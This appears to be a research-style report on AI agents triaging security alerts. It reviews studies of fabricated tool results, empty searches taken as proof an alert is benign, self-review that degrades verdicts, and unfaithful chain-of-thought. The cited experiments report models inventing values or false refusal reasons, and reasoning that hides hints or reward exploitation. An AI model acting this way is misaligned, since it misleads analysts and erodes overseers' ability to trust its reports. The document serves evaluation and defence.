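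Checking each claim in a summary doesn't reveal what the summary omits. A summary of the WS-14 investigation could describe r1, r2 and r3 accurately but leave out the change calendar search that returned nothing. A reviewer would find the gap only by going through the evidence trail and looking for what the summary left out. The finding also supports keeping a person involved, though for triage that reduces the time saved.

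### Rates for current models

No fabrication rate appears to have been published for triage rationales from models released in 2026. eX-NIDS used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are far behind current models, and Anand and colleagues tested models from 2025. Newer models may well misquote less, but the published measurements can't confirm this.

Studies of triage usually grade only the verdicts. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts. It reports how well they separated true from false positives and assigned priorities, along with their running time and cost. These measures can't show whether a model invented the reason it gave for a correct verdict.

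The nearest 2026 figure from security work comes from *Beyond the Syntax*, in which language models wrote detection rules for a network intrusion detector from information about a threat. The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that wasn't in the supplied information, or if its description pointed to a vulnerability or exploit that was neither supplied nor logically connected to a supplied vulnerability. They counted 2.81% of rules as hallucinated when the prompt contained no proof-of-concept exploits, and 12.91% when it did.

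The researchers chose these two kinds of error because they are easy to count automatically. A triage system could run a similar count on its own rationales by listing every address, account and machine name that doesn't appear in the retrieved records. This count would miss misread values and invented baselines, but it would give a SOC a minimum error rate for its own product.

### Causes that experiments have tested

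The best experiments on the causes of fabricated evidence come from outside security. They show that an agent can report a search it never ran because of how the surrounding software handles its output. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 33,583 saved runs of 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The detection rules were conservative, so the true rates may be higher.

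Gurram traces most of these cases to one design choice. A model could write a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software gave the answer priority and ended the run, so the request never reached the tool and the answer relied on a result the model had made up. A triage system can avoid this by stopping the model as soon as it requests a search and refusing an answer until the result is in the log.

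People didn't reliably spot these fabrications. Three annotators graded 100 runs against a short description of each task. Their majority grade differed from that of Gurram's program, which recomputed the correct results, in 18 of the 85 runs the program could check. In eight of those 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but they hadn't seen what the tools should have returned. An analyst who reads a rationale without opening the tool log is in the same position.

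Gurram also tested searches sent to the wrong target, which in triage could lead to a value from the wrong host. The software secretly changed one detail of the agent's first request, such as London to Manchester or one patient number to another. To succeed, the agent had to notice the mismatch and repeat the search correctly. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was only 2.5 percentage points when a panel of three language models graded the same answers against the task descriptions.

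The equivalent in a SOC would be searching for WS-41 instead of WS-14. The records would be real and the quotations exact, so the check has to compare the machine in the record with the one in the claim. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and error rates were high even without the changed detail, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested what a model reports when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a server's processor load. The model had to call a tool, which always failed in one of eight ways. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning, or declined for a made-up reason such as a lack of permission. The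 rates below are for a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the returned value.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but the value was redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", but the value was garbled | 23.3% |
| "OK", but the information was out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "OK", but the needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but there was no data | 8.1% |
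| "OK", but the response broke off before the value | 3.5% |

The model honestly reported tool failures that were stated explicitly, but often didn't when it had to infer them from the response. The researchers counted answers as dishonest if they contained invented numbers, but also if they repeated a garbled or redacted value as if it were genuine. The study's main figures don't separate these two kinds of answer. The 45.3% for redacted values may overstate the danger, because an answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead hardly anyone.

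Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. These statements were accurate at least 99.7% of the time. Software can search them for the word "FAILED" and send those alerts to a person. The requirement looks easy to add to a triage agent, though somebody should test it on security tools first.

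### Causes that remain conjecture

Truncated responses caused few dishonest answers in the test by Sethi and colleagues, between 3.5% and 10.5% depending on the prompt. But the model could see that the value was missing. A SIEM that returns only 5 of WS-14's 300 connections may not indicate that the rest are missing, and a statement that retrieval succeeded would then be accurate. It seems sensible for the software to write "5 of 300 rows" into the result, but none of these studies tested whether this prevents the error.

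*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* limited the model to 25 events per alert. Of the 114 alerts, 65 contained an event from an attack, but the model received such an event for only 59. For the other six, it had to explain a real attack without seeing any of the attack's events. This makes unsupported explanations more likely, but the researchers didn't count them.

A model may lose track of details in a long prompt. In *Beyond the Syntax*, the rise in hallucinated rules was steepest for models that struggled with large contexts. However, the exploit material changed the prompts' content as well as their length, so length may not be the cause. Anand and colleagues gave two Gemini models from 200 to 1,600 lines of log data at once and found that detection performance stayed fairly stable, but they did not measure misquotation in that test.

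Systems that avoid long prompts can introduce errors in another way. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an incident analysis agent that splits any analysis output above a set limit, such as 64,000 tokens, into segments. A language model summarizes the segments in order, carrying each summary into the next segment. A wrong address in an early summary could survive every later step, and the final model would then repeat the error even while quoting its source correctly.

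**Near-identical identifiers.** Logs are full of names such as WS-14 and WS-41, addresses that differ in one digit, and long process numbers. Models could plausibly confuse them, as people do, but none of these studies tested this by varying how similar the identifiers were while keeping everything else the same. A simple experiment would be to take one set of logs, give the machines names that are either easy or hard to tell apart, and count the misattributed values in each version.

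**Missing technical knowledge.** Kaneko, Okada and colleagues argue in *PAIEL* that language models typically haven't learned protocol specifications in training, so they can't infer what a field means unless the prompt explains it. The gains in eX-NIDS from a prompt with field definitions and protocol names fit this argument, but they could also have come from the address information in the same prompt.

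Language models are trained on many accounts of intrusions, so a few suggestive details may be enough for a model to fill in the rest of a familiar attack story. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models had raised. In 18 of them, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In 17 it also relied on the order of events. One harmless scheduled task really was called "clear_logs" and ran a file named "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation described the task's name as "the most damning evidence".

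The researchers compared the models' reasoning with the logs, but didn't rename the task to see whether the verdict would change. Four of the 19 cases were also ambiguous enough that another security team might have wanted to investigate them. The pattern suggests, but doesn't establish, that stories influence the verdicts.

The prompt can also encourage unsupported explanations. In eX-NIDS, the model was told that the flow was malicious and asked for the reasons, so it cited ordinary port numbers as evidence. On WS-14, the model reached for a familiar harmless explanation instead, adding "scheduled maintenance" because software management at night usually means patching.

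Tsegai and colleagues try to guard against this in the prompt for their judge model. The prompt tells the judge to form its own impression of the tool results before it weighs the other models' arguments. The judge may call an alert a false positive only if the evidence positively explains the activity as benign, or if the alert shows no sign of attack tools, probing or abnormal behavior. The agent on WS-14 would have needed a maintenance record to meet the first condition. A model might invent that record, so software still has to check that it exists.

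## Empty searches offered as evidence that an alert is benign

Triage agents often dismiss an alert because they "found no related activity". This is probably the weakest of the common justifications, even when the agent did run the search and reported the result accurately. A search can return nothing because nothing happened, because the agent searched in the wrong place, or because the search failed.

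### What an empty result is worth

Query q4 searched the change calendar for work on WS-14 and returned no results. Each of the three reasons could explain this:

| Reason | How it could apply to q4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Nobody had planned any work on WS-14 that night |
| Wrong place | The calendar lists the job under "all workstations", or the patching team keeps its own calendar |
| Failed search | The agent's account couldn't read the calendar, and the software turned the refusal into an empty list |

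q4 doesn't support the agent's claim of scheduled maintenance. It is evidence against the claim if nobody had planned any work, and it has no bearing on the claim if the agent searched the wrong calendar or couldn't read the right one.

Query q4 looked for a harmless explanation. More often, "no related activity" refers to a search for signs of an attack, such as antivirus alerts on WS-14 or other machines that contacted 203.0.113.20. An empty result then does count in favor of "benign", but its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a real attack. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

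$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{empty})}{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{empty})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{empty} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{empty} \mid \text{benign})}$$

Suppose 18% of alerts come from attacks, and the search never returns anything for a benign alert. If the search finds traces of 90% of attacks, an empty result lowers the probability of an attack from 18% to about 2%. If it finds traces of only 10%, the probability falls to 16.5%. The rationale would read the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know what the search covered and what it could have found.

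### Searches that the server misunderstands

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines searches that appear to succeed even though the server has misinterpreted them. On one commercial people-search service, a query for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same query with "vice_president" returned none. The server reported success both times.

The researchers gave twelve language models ordinary questions to answer with such services. In 94 runs, the last search returned no rows. In 41% of these runs the model told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In 11 runs the model tried another search term, but never the right one. The data had nothing to do with security, and the researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used. Still, a triage agent could make the same mistake if it searched for "maintenance" in a change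 calendar that files patching under "PATCH".

Listing the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable definition was the most effective remedy. For one search field, this reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Li and colleagues also recommend repeating an empty search without its filter. For q4, the agent would request every calendar entry for that night. If it found a job for "all workstations", that would be the missing explanation. If the calendar had no entries for any machine all month, the agent probably lacked access or had the wrong calendar.

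Software can also test whether a server applied a filter at all. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use the fact that the records matching a condition and those not matching it must add up to the total. For q4 this means

$$N(\text{tonight, WS-14}) + N(\text{tonight, not WS-14}) = N(\text{tonight}).$$

Counts of 0, 12 and 12 would pass, while 0, 12 and 15 would reveal a fault. But the counts would also pass if the calendar spelled the machine's name "WS-014", because the server would have correctly applied the wrong filter.

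Warning a model that a check has failed may not stop it from relying on the result. Dip and colleagues tested seven models on tasks where the server returned wrong counts. Without any check, 74.0% of answers were wrong, and a warning reduced this only to 70.1%. When the software withheld the suspect count, 1.7% were wrong, mostly because the models now responded that they couldn't determine the answer. The tests didn't cover empty results, but triage software could similarly reject a benign verdict that rests on an empty search, and mark the alert undecided, unless a broader search returns something. Analysts would then have more undecided alerts to review.

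### A clean lookup at 3CX

People also mistake a clean lookup for proof that an alert is benign. In March 2023, hackers planted malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, which makes business phone software. Detections of suspicious behavior by the app surged on March 22, according to Splunk's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*. Customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum that day, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023).

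In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company uploaded its app to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, he said, "so we just left it at that". Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes him as saying another check a few days later gave the same result. CrowdStrike identified the malicious activity on March 29.

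The case fits the pattern, although people made the decision and had another reason for it. Galea told CyberScoop that antivirus products often flag apps like 3CX's, so the company didn't take the alerts very seriously. The lookup also examined the wrong thing, because VirusTotal scanned the file and the alerts concerned what the app did on customers' machines. Repeating the scan added little, because a scan that misses new malicious code once will probably miss it again. Apple had also checked the Mac version for malware and detected none.

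### Attack alerts dismissed without records

Tsegai and colleagues measured how triage agents respond to empty searches. They built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The benchmark contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. An agent receives one alert and has to decide what else to look up before it escalates or dismisses the alert.

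Many benchmarks don't require the model to search for evidence. In the triage test of *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, each alert came with the relevant network traffic, and GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. The two benchmarks used different models and data, so the need to search explains only part of the difference in results, and the size of that part is unknown.

The researchers tested five ways of organizing an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

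| Method | Procedure | Maximum searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its decision | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 10 |

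Direct-Prompt did best, but still missed 40.4% of attack alerts. CoVe missed 70.2%. The methods were far more likely to dismiss an attack alert when none of their searches had returned a record:

| Method | Attack alerts dismissed, no records | Attack alerts dismissed, some records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

Without records, Self-Consistency and CoVe also dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. For benign alerts, having records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

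More searching didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search had returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. On the 120 attack alerts where both systems had found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated 85, so they performed about equally well when they had evidence. But ReAct ended up with no records more often than Direct-Prompt did, and it dismissed nearly every alert in those cases.

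The researchers didn't deliberately hide records from the agents, so the study can't prove that the empty searches caused the dismissals. Attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognize for other reasons. Empty searches also can't explain every mistake. Of the 602 attacks missed across the five methods, the agent had found no records in 211 and at least one in the other 391. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the model closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had received an event from the attack itself.

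### The arithmetic of the empty search

Whether these dismissals were reasonable depends on how many were correct. The table below combines all five methods, so an alert can count up to five times in the first row.

| Group | Benign | Attack | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed with no records | 937 | 211 | 18.4% |
| All alerts in the sample | 1,022 | 225 | 18.0% |

Attacks make up 211 / (937 + 211), or 18.4%, of the alerts in the first row and 225 / 1,247, or 18.0%, of the whole sample. Someone dismissing alerts at random would have dismissed attacks about as often, so among these dismissals the empty result carried almost no information about whether the alert was an attack.

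The first row leaves out investigations that found no records but ended in an escalation. Every method dismissed at least 80% of the attack alerts for which it found no records, so at most 52 attack cases are missing. The paper doesn't give the number of missing benign cases, so the exact share of attacks among all investigations without records is unknown.

Most of these dismissals were correct because most alerts were benign. Attacks are usually much rarer in a working SOC, so an agent that dismissed every alert after an empty search would have high overall accuracy. To notice the problem, the SOC would need to test the agent on known attacks or count how many dismissals are based only on empty searches.

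The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. CoVe averaged 1.68 before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

### Self-review in the same context

As a safeguard, the agent can review its decision before submitting it. Self-Refine and CoVe both do this within the same context, so the model's earlier reasoning is still in the prompt. With both methods, the agent made fewer correct decisions after the review than before it. F1 in the table combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were right.

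| Method | Wrong decisions repaired | Correct decisions broken | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine's review mostly made it escalate too much, raising the number of benign alerts it escalated from 8 to 65. CoVe's review reduced the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without any new record, so the model had mostly reinterpreted the records it already had. An analyst shouldn't trust a rationale more just because it includes a claim that the agent double-checked the verdict.

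*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that Self-Refine, a self-review method, raised average scores on six general benchmarks, including one of grade-school mathematics problems. Triage may be harder to improve this way because the missing fact is often in the logs, and the model can't retrieve it by rereading the same prompt.

A fresh context may not help much by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that models correct errors better when they receive the text as someone else's work. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reexamined that experiment on code and documents, and found that review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the original session, which was not a statistically significant difference.

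### How AIDA investigates an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to require stronger evidence for a dismissal than the five methods did. On the WS-14 alert, it might work as follows:

1. **Search.** A model called the Strategist chooses the searches. Ordinary software, the Executor, runs them and writes each result to an append-only ledger, where later steps can add entries but not change old ones. The ledger distinguishes searches that found records, searches that ran but found nothing, and searches that failed. It would list q4 as having run without a match.
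2. **Commit.** The Strategist commits to a thesis, a proposed verdict with citations and a confidence score. It has to do this after five searches at the latest. For WS-14, the thesis might be "benign, scheduled maintenance", citing r1 and q4.
3. **Challenge.** A separate model call, the Adversary, receives the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that something is missing. Here it could point out that q4 found no maintenance.
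4. **Judge.** The Judge compares the thesis and the challenge with the evidence. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires positive evidence of a benign cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
5. **Continue or decide.** If something important is missing, the Judge names it and starts another round. It might ask whether the management server sent a job to WS-14 at 02:13. After three rounds at most, it has to decide.

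AIDA has no "undecided" verdict. If the management server's job log were unavailable, WS-14 might not meet the standard for either escalation or dismissal, and the Judge would still have to choose one. Under its instructions, a missed attack is worse than a needless escalation, so it would presumably escalate.

Of the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 that came from attacks (3.1% of attack alerts), compared with 91 (40.4%) for Direct-Prompt. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than the 8.5% to 14.0% sent by the five other methods. Most of the extra work was worthwhile, because about 218 of the 230 alerts that AIDA escalated came from the attack. (The 18.4% matches the share of attacks among the dismissals without records only by coincidence.)

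AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It always found at least one record before reaching a verdict on an attack alert. Only ten investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, but four of them ended in a missed attack, so empty searches were still a warning sign.

### Where the improvement came from

The separate review probably wasn't what reduced the number of missed attacks. In all 31 decisions that the Judge corrected, the Strategist had wanted to escalate a benign alert. The Judge never rescued an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss. Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

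| Version | Attacks caught | Escalations that were right | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 92.6% | 90.9% | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 94.4% | 85.0% | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 96.3% | 92.9% | 15,383 |
| All three | 92.6% | 98.0% | 36,988 |

The full system caught the same number of attacks as the Strategist alone and raised fewer false alarms, but it used more than five times as much text. Each attack in this test changes the share caught by nearly two percentage points, so small differences in that share mean little.

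The Strategist's instructions may account for much of the improvement. They tell it to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result, and they state that a lack of related events is not evidence that an alert is benign. They also recommend escalation if the alert itself contains signs of an attack tool. The researchers didn't test these instructions separately, for example by adding them to ReAct. A SOC could try that first because it takes almost no work.

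The benchmark is narrow. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither raised any benign alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Such a filter would fail on many other networks, where harmless errors trigger the same rules. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts from service scanning or attempts to gain higher privileges. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario.

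They then ran AIDA, without the five other methods, on another scenario from the same collection of logs. It caught 19 of about 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts. The one it missed came from a scan that tried many different web addresses. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert. That address occurred only once in the scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal. All three relied on the same search, so independent review couldn't make up for the evidence it failed to retrieve.

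ALERT-BENCH also doesn't test the kind of information the WS-14 verdict needed. Its tools search logs and look up machines, but they don't include a change calendar. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding tools for maintenance and change records. An empty result from such a tool would need the same checks as q4.

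## Whether the rationale reflects what drove the verdict

A rationale can cite real records and describe them correctly but leave out whatever decided the verdict. Citation checks can't catch this because they compare the rationale with the logs, not with how the model reached its verdict. Researchers look for such omissions by changing something the model reads or writes, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments used exam questions rather than security alerts.

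### Three runs on WS-14

Suppose the agent dismisses the WS-14 alert with the rationale "Benign, because a software-management agent launched the command (r1)." Record r1 does name the management agent. The alert also has a severity label, "low", which the author of the detection rule chose, and the rationale doesn't mention it. An engineer then runs the agent on two altered copies of the alert, with these invented results:

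| Copy | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Benign | A software-management agent launched the command (r1) |
| Severity label changed to "high" | Malicious | The command was encoded (r1), and WS-14 connected to an outside address (r2) |
| Parent process in r1 changed to an email program | Benign | A user had logged on shortly before (r3) |

Every fact in the last column is true of the copy the agent received. But the verdict changed with the label, which no rationale mentions, and stayed the same when the engineer removed the fact the first rationale cited. The agent could justify either verdict because some facts in the records look harmless and others look suspicious.

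The severity label may be sensible to consider, since the rule's author probably knew how often the rule fires on harmless activity. But an analyst who knew the label had decided the verdict would realize that the agent had added almost nothing to the detector's own assessment. The rationale instead makes it look as though a separate investigation reached the same conclusion.

A host's name or history could have the same effect. Tsegai and colleagues seem to have anticipated this in AIDA. If the same host shows other suspicious activity, their prompt instructs the Judge to assess whether the activity in this alert belongs to the attack, "not merely whether the host has any malicious activity". This instruction may help, but only a test can show whether the host still influences the verdict.

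Grading explanations against a description of the attack, as Anand and colleagues did, doesn't test whether they reflect what drove the verdict either. A model whose verdict depended only on a suspicious file name could still get full marks by describing the attack accurately.

### Changing the input

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues published an influential version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put worked examples in the prompt and reordered the answer options so that the correct one always came first. This pattern made models more likely to answer new questions wrongly. The models' explanations changed to fit the wrong answers and didn't mention the pattern.

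Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could take one. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throws. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

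Changing a detail that the explanation relies on should usually change the verdict, and changing a detail it treats as unimportant should leave the verdict the same. The engineer's copies of the WS-14 alert include one test of each kind, and the agent failed both.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second group of tests changes that text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and altered them in four ways:

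1. **Cut it short.** They removed everything after a certain sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is the same wherever the cut falls, the model had probably settled on it before it wrote the reasoning.
2. **Add a mistake.** They replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the altered text said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%.
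3. **Replace it with dots.** If dots helped as much as reasoning, the benefit might come from extra computation that the text doesn't reveal.
4. **Reword it.** If rewording reduced accuracy, the original wording might contain information that a human reader can't see.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original. Results on the first two tests varied widely with the questions. In the table, 0 means the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

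| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions, which it could already answer without reasoning. A triage agent may likewise be able to reach a verdict on a routine-looking alert without reasoning, in which case the reasoning it writes for routine dismissals would be the least informative about what drove the verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this on alerts.

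Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The models they tested are now old, and models trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

Reasoning can also pass these tests while omitting what shaped it. Suppose the "low" label leads the agent to write three sentences in favor of "benign" that never mention the label, and the agent bases its verdict on them. Cutting or corrupting those sentences would change the verdict, so the reasoning would pass.

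*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that tells it to leave an expected item out of its answer. One inserted sentence says to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and another gives hatred of humans as the reason. The paper then tests whether the model discloses the influence and concludes, as its title says, that models won't. In triage, a sentence that an earlier model call wrote could influence a verdict in the same way without appearing in the rationale.

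### Planting a hint

Planting a hint in a question can expose an influence that the model's reasoning leaves out. Researchers ask a question without a hint, then again with a hint that points to a particular answer. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, they count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The severity label on WS-14 is a naturally occurring hint of this kind.

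Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from two academic benchmarks. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't show an analyst that an explanation is faithful. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates only modestly. In another experiment, models learned to exploit hints for reward and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

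Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's changed answers. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. A SOC therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

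Models were least open about consistency hints, at a rate of 35.5%, followed by sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, at 53.9%. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code. A triage agent that receives an earlier analyst's opinion faces something similar to a sycophancy hint.

The most important result for triage is probably that a keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may also arise because final answers are shorter and omit more of everything. Either way, an analyst who reads only the rationale would miss most of these acknowledgments, and some providers withhold the reasoning.

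The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. One method might count "I notice the label says low", while another might require the model to say that the label affected its verdict. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

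### Comparing influence with mentions

A planted hint tests one influence that the researcher already suspects. *Walk the Talk* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares all the main factors in a question with those that the explanations mention. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

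The method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the factors in the question, such as age or gender, and other values they could have.
2. It rewrites the question with one factor changed or removed.
3. The tested model answers each version many times.
4. The researchers compare how much each factor affected the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

For a question $x$ with a factor $C$ whose current value is $c$, the influence is

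$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $V'$ is the set of the factor's other possible values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the rewritten question, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change has no effect on these probabilities and grows as the effect grows.

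Suppose an agent calls the original WS-14 alert benign in 90% of runs and malicious in 10%. With the severity label changed to "high", the shares are 30% and 70%. The influence of the label is then

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03.$$

If changing the parent process only moves the shares to 85% and 15%, its influence is about 0.01. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each factor's influence and the share of explanations that mention it. If 95% of explanations mention the parent process and none mention the label, the correlation for these two factors is −1, the worst possible score.

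Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
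| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model had the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain.

The individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is incompetent.

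| Factor | GPT-3.5: influence | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: influence | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models avoid judgments when a question mentions social identity. A triage agent that answers "undecided" and cites a lack of evidence could similarly have reached that verdict for another reason.

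GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question although it almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which had the second strongest influence on its answers. One overall score can therefore hide a serious omission, so a SOC that uses this method should look at each factor separately.

A medical question comes closer to triage, because explaining the answer requires selecting from a list of findings. In the question, a young woman collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused further treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the most influence on Claude's choice of long-term treatment (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10).

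The method has limits that would matter in a SOC. GPT-4o, which rewrote the questions, sometimes made mistakes. The method also has trouble with factors that vary together, as a machine's name, owner and network address often do.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

If an explanation consists of quoted evidence, researchers can test it by deletion. DeYoung and colleagues popularized two such measures in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for rationales. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its original verdict on the input $x$. Let $x_E$ be the cited evidence alone, and $x_{\setminus E}$ the input without that evidence. Then

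$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_E), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus E}).$$

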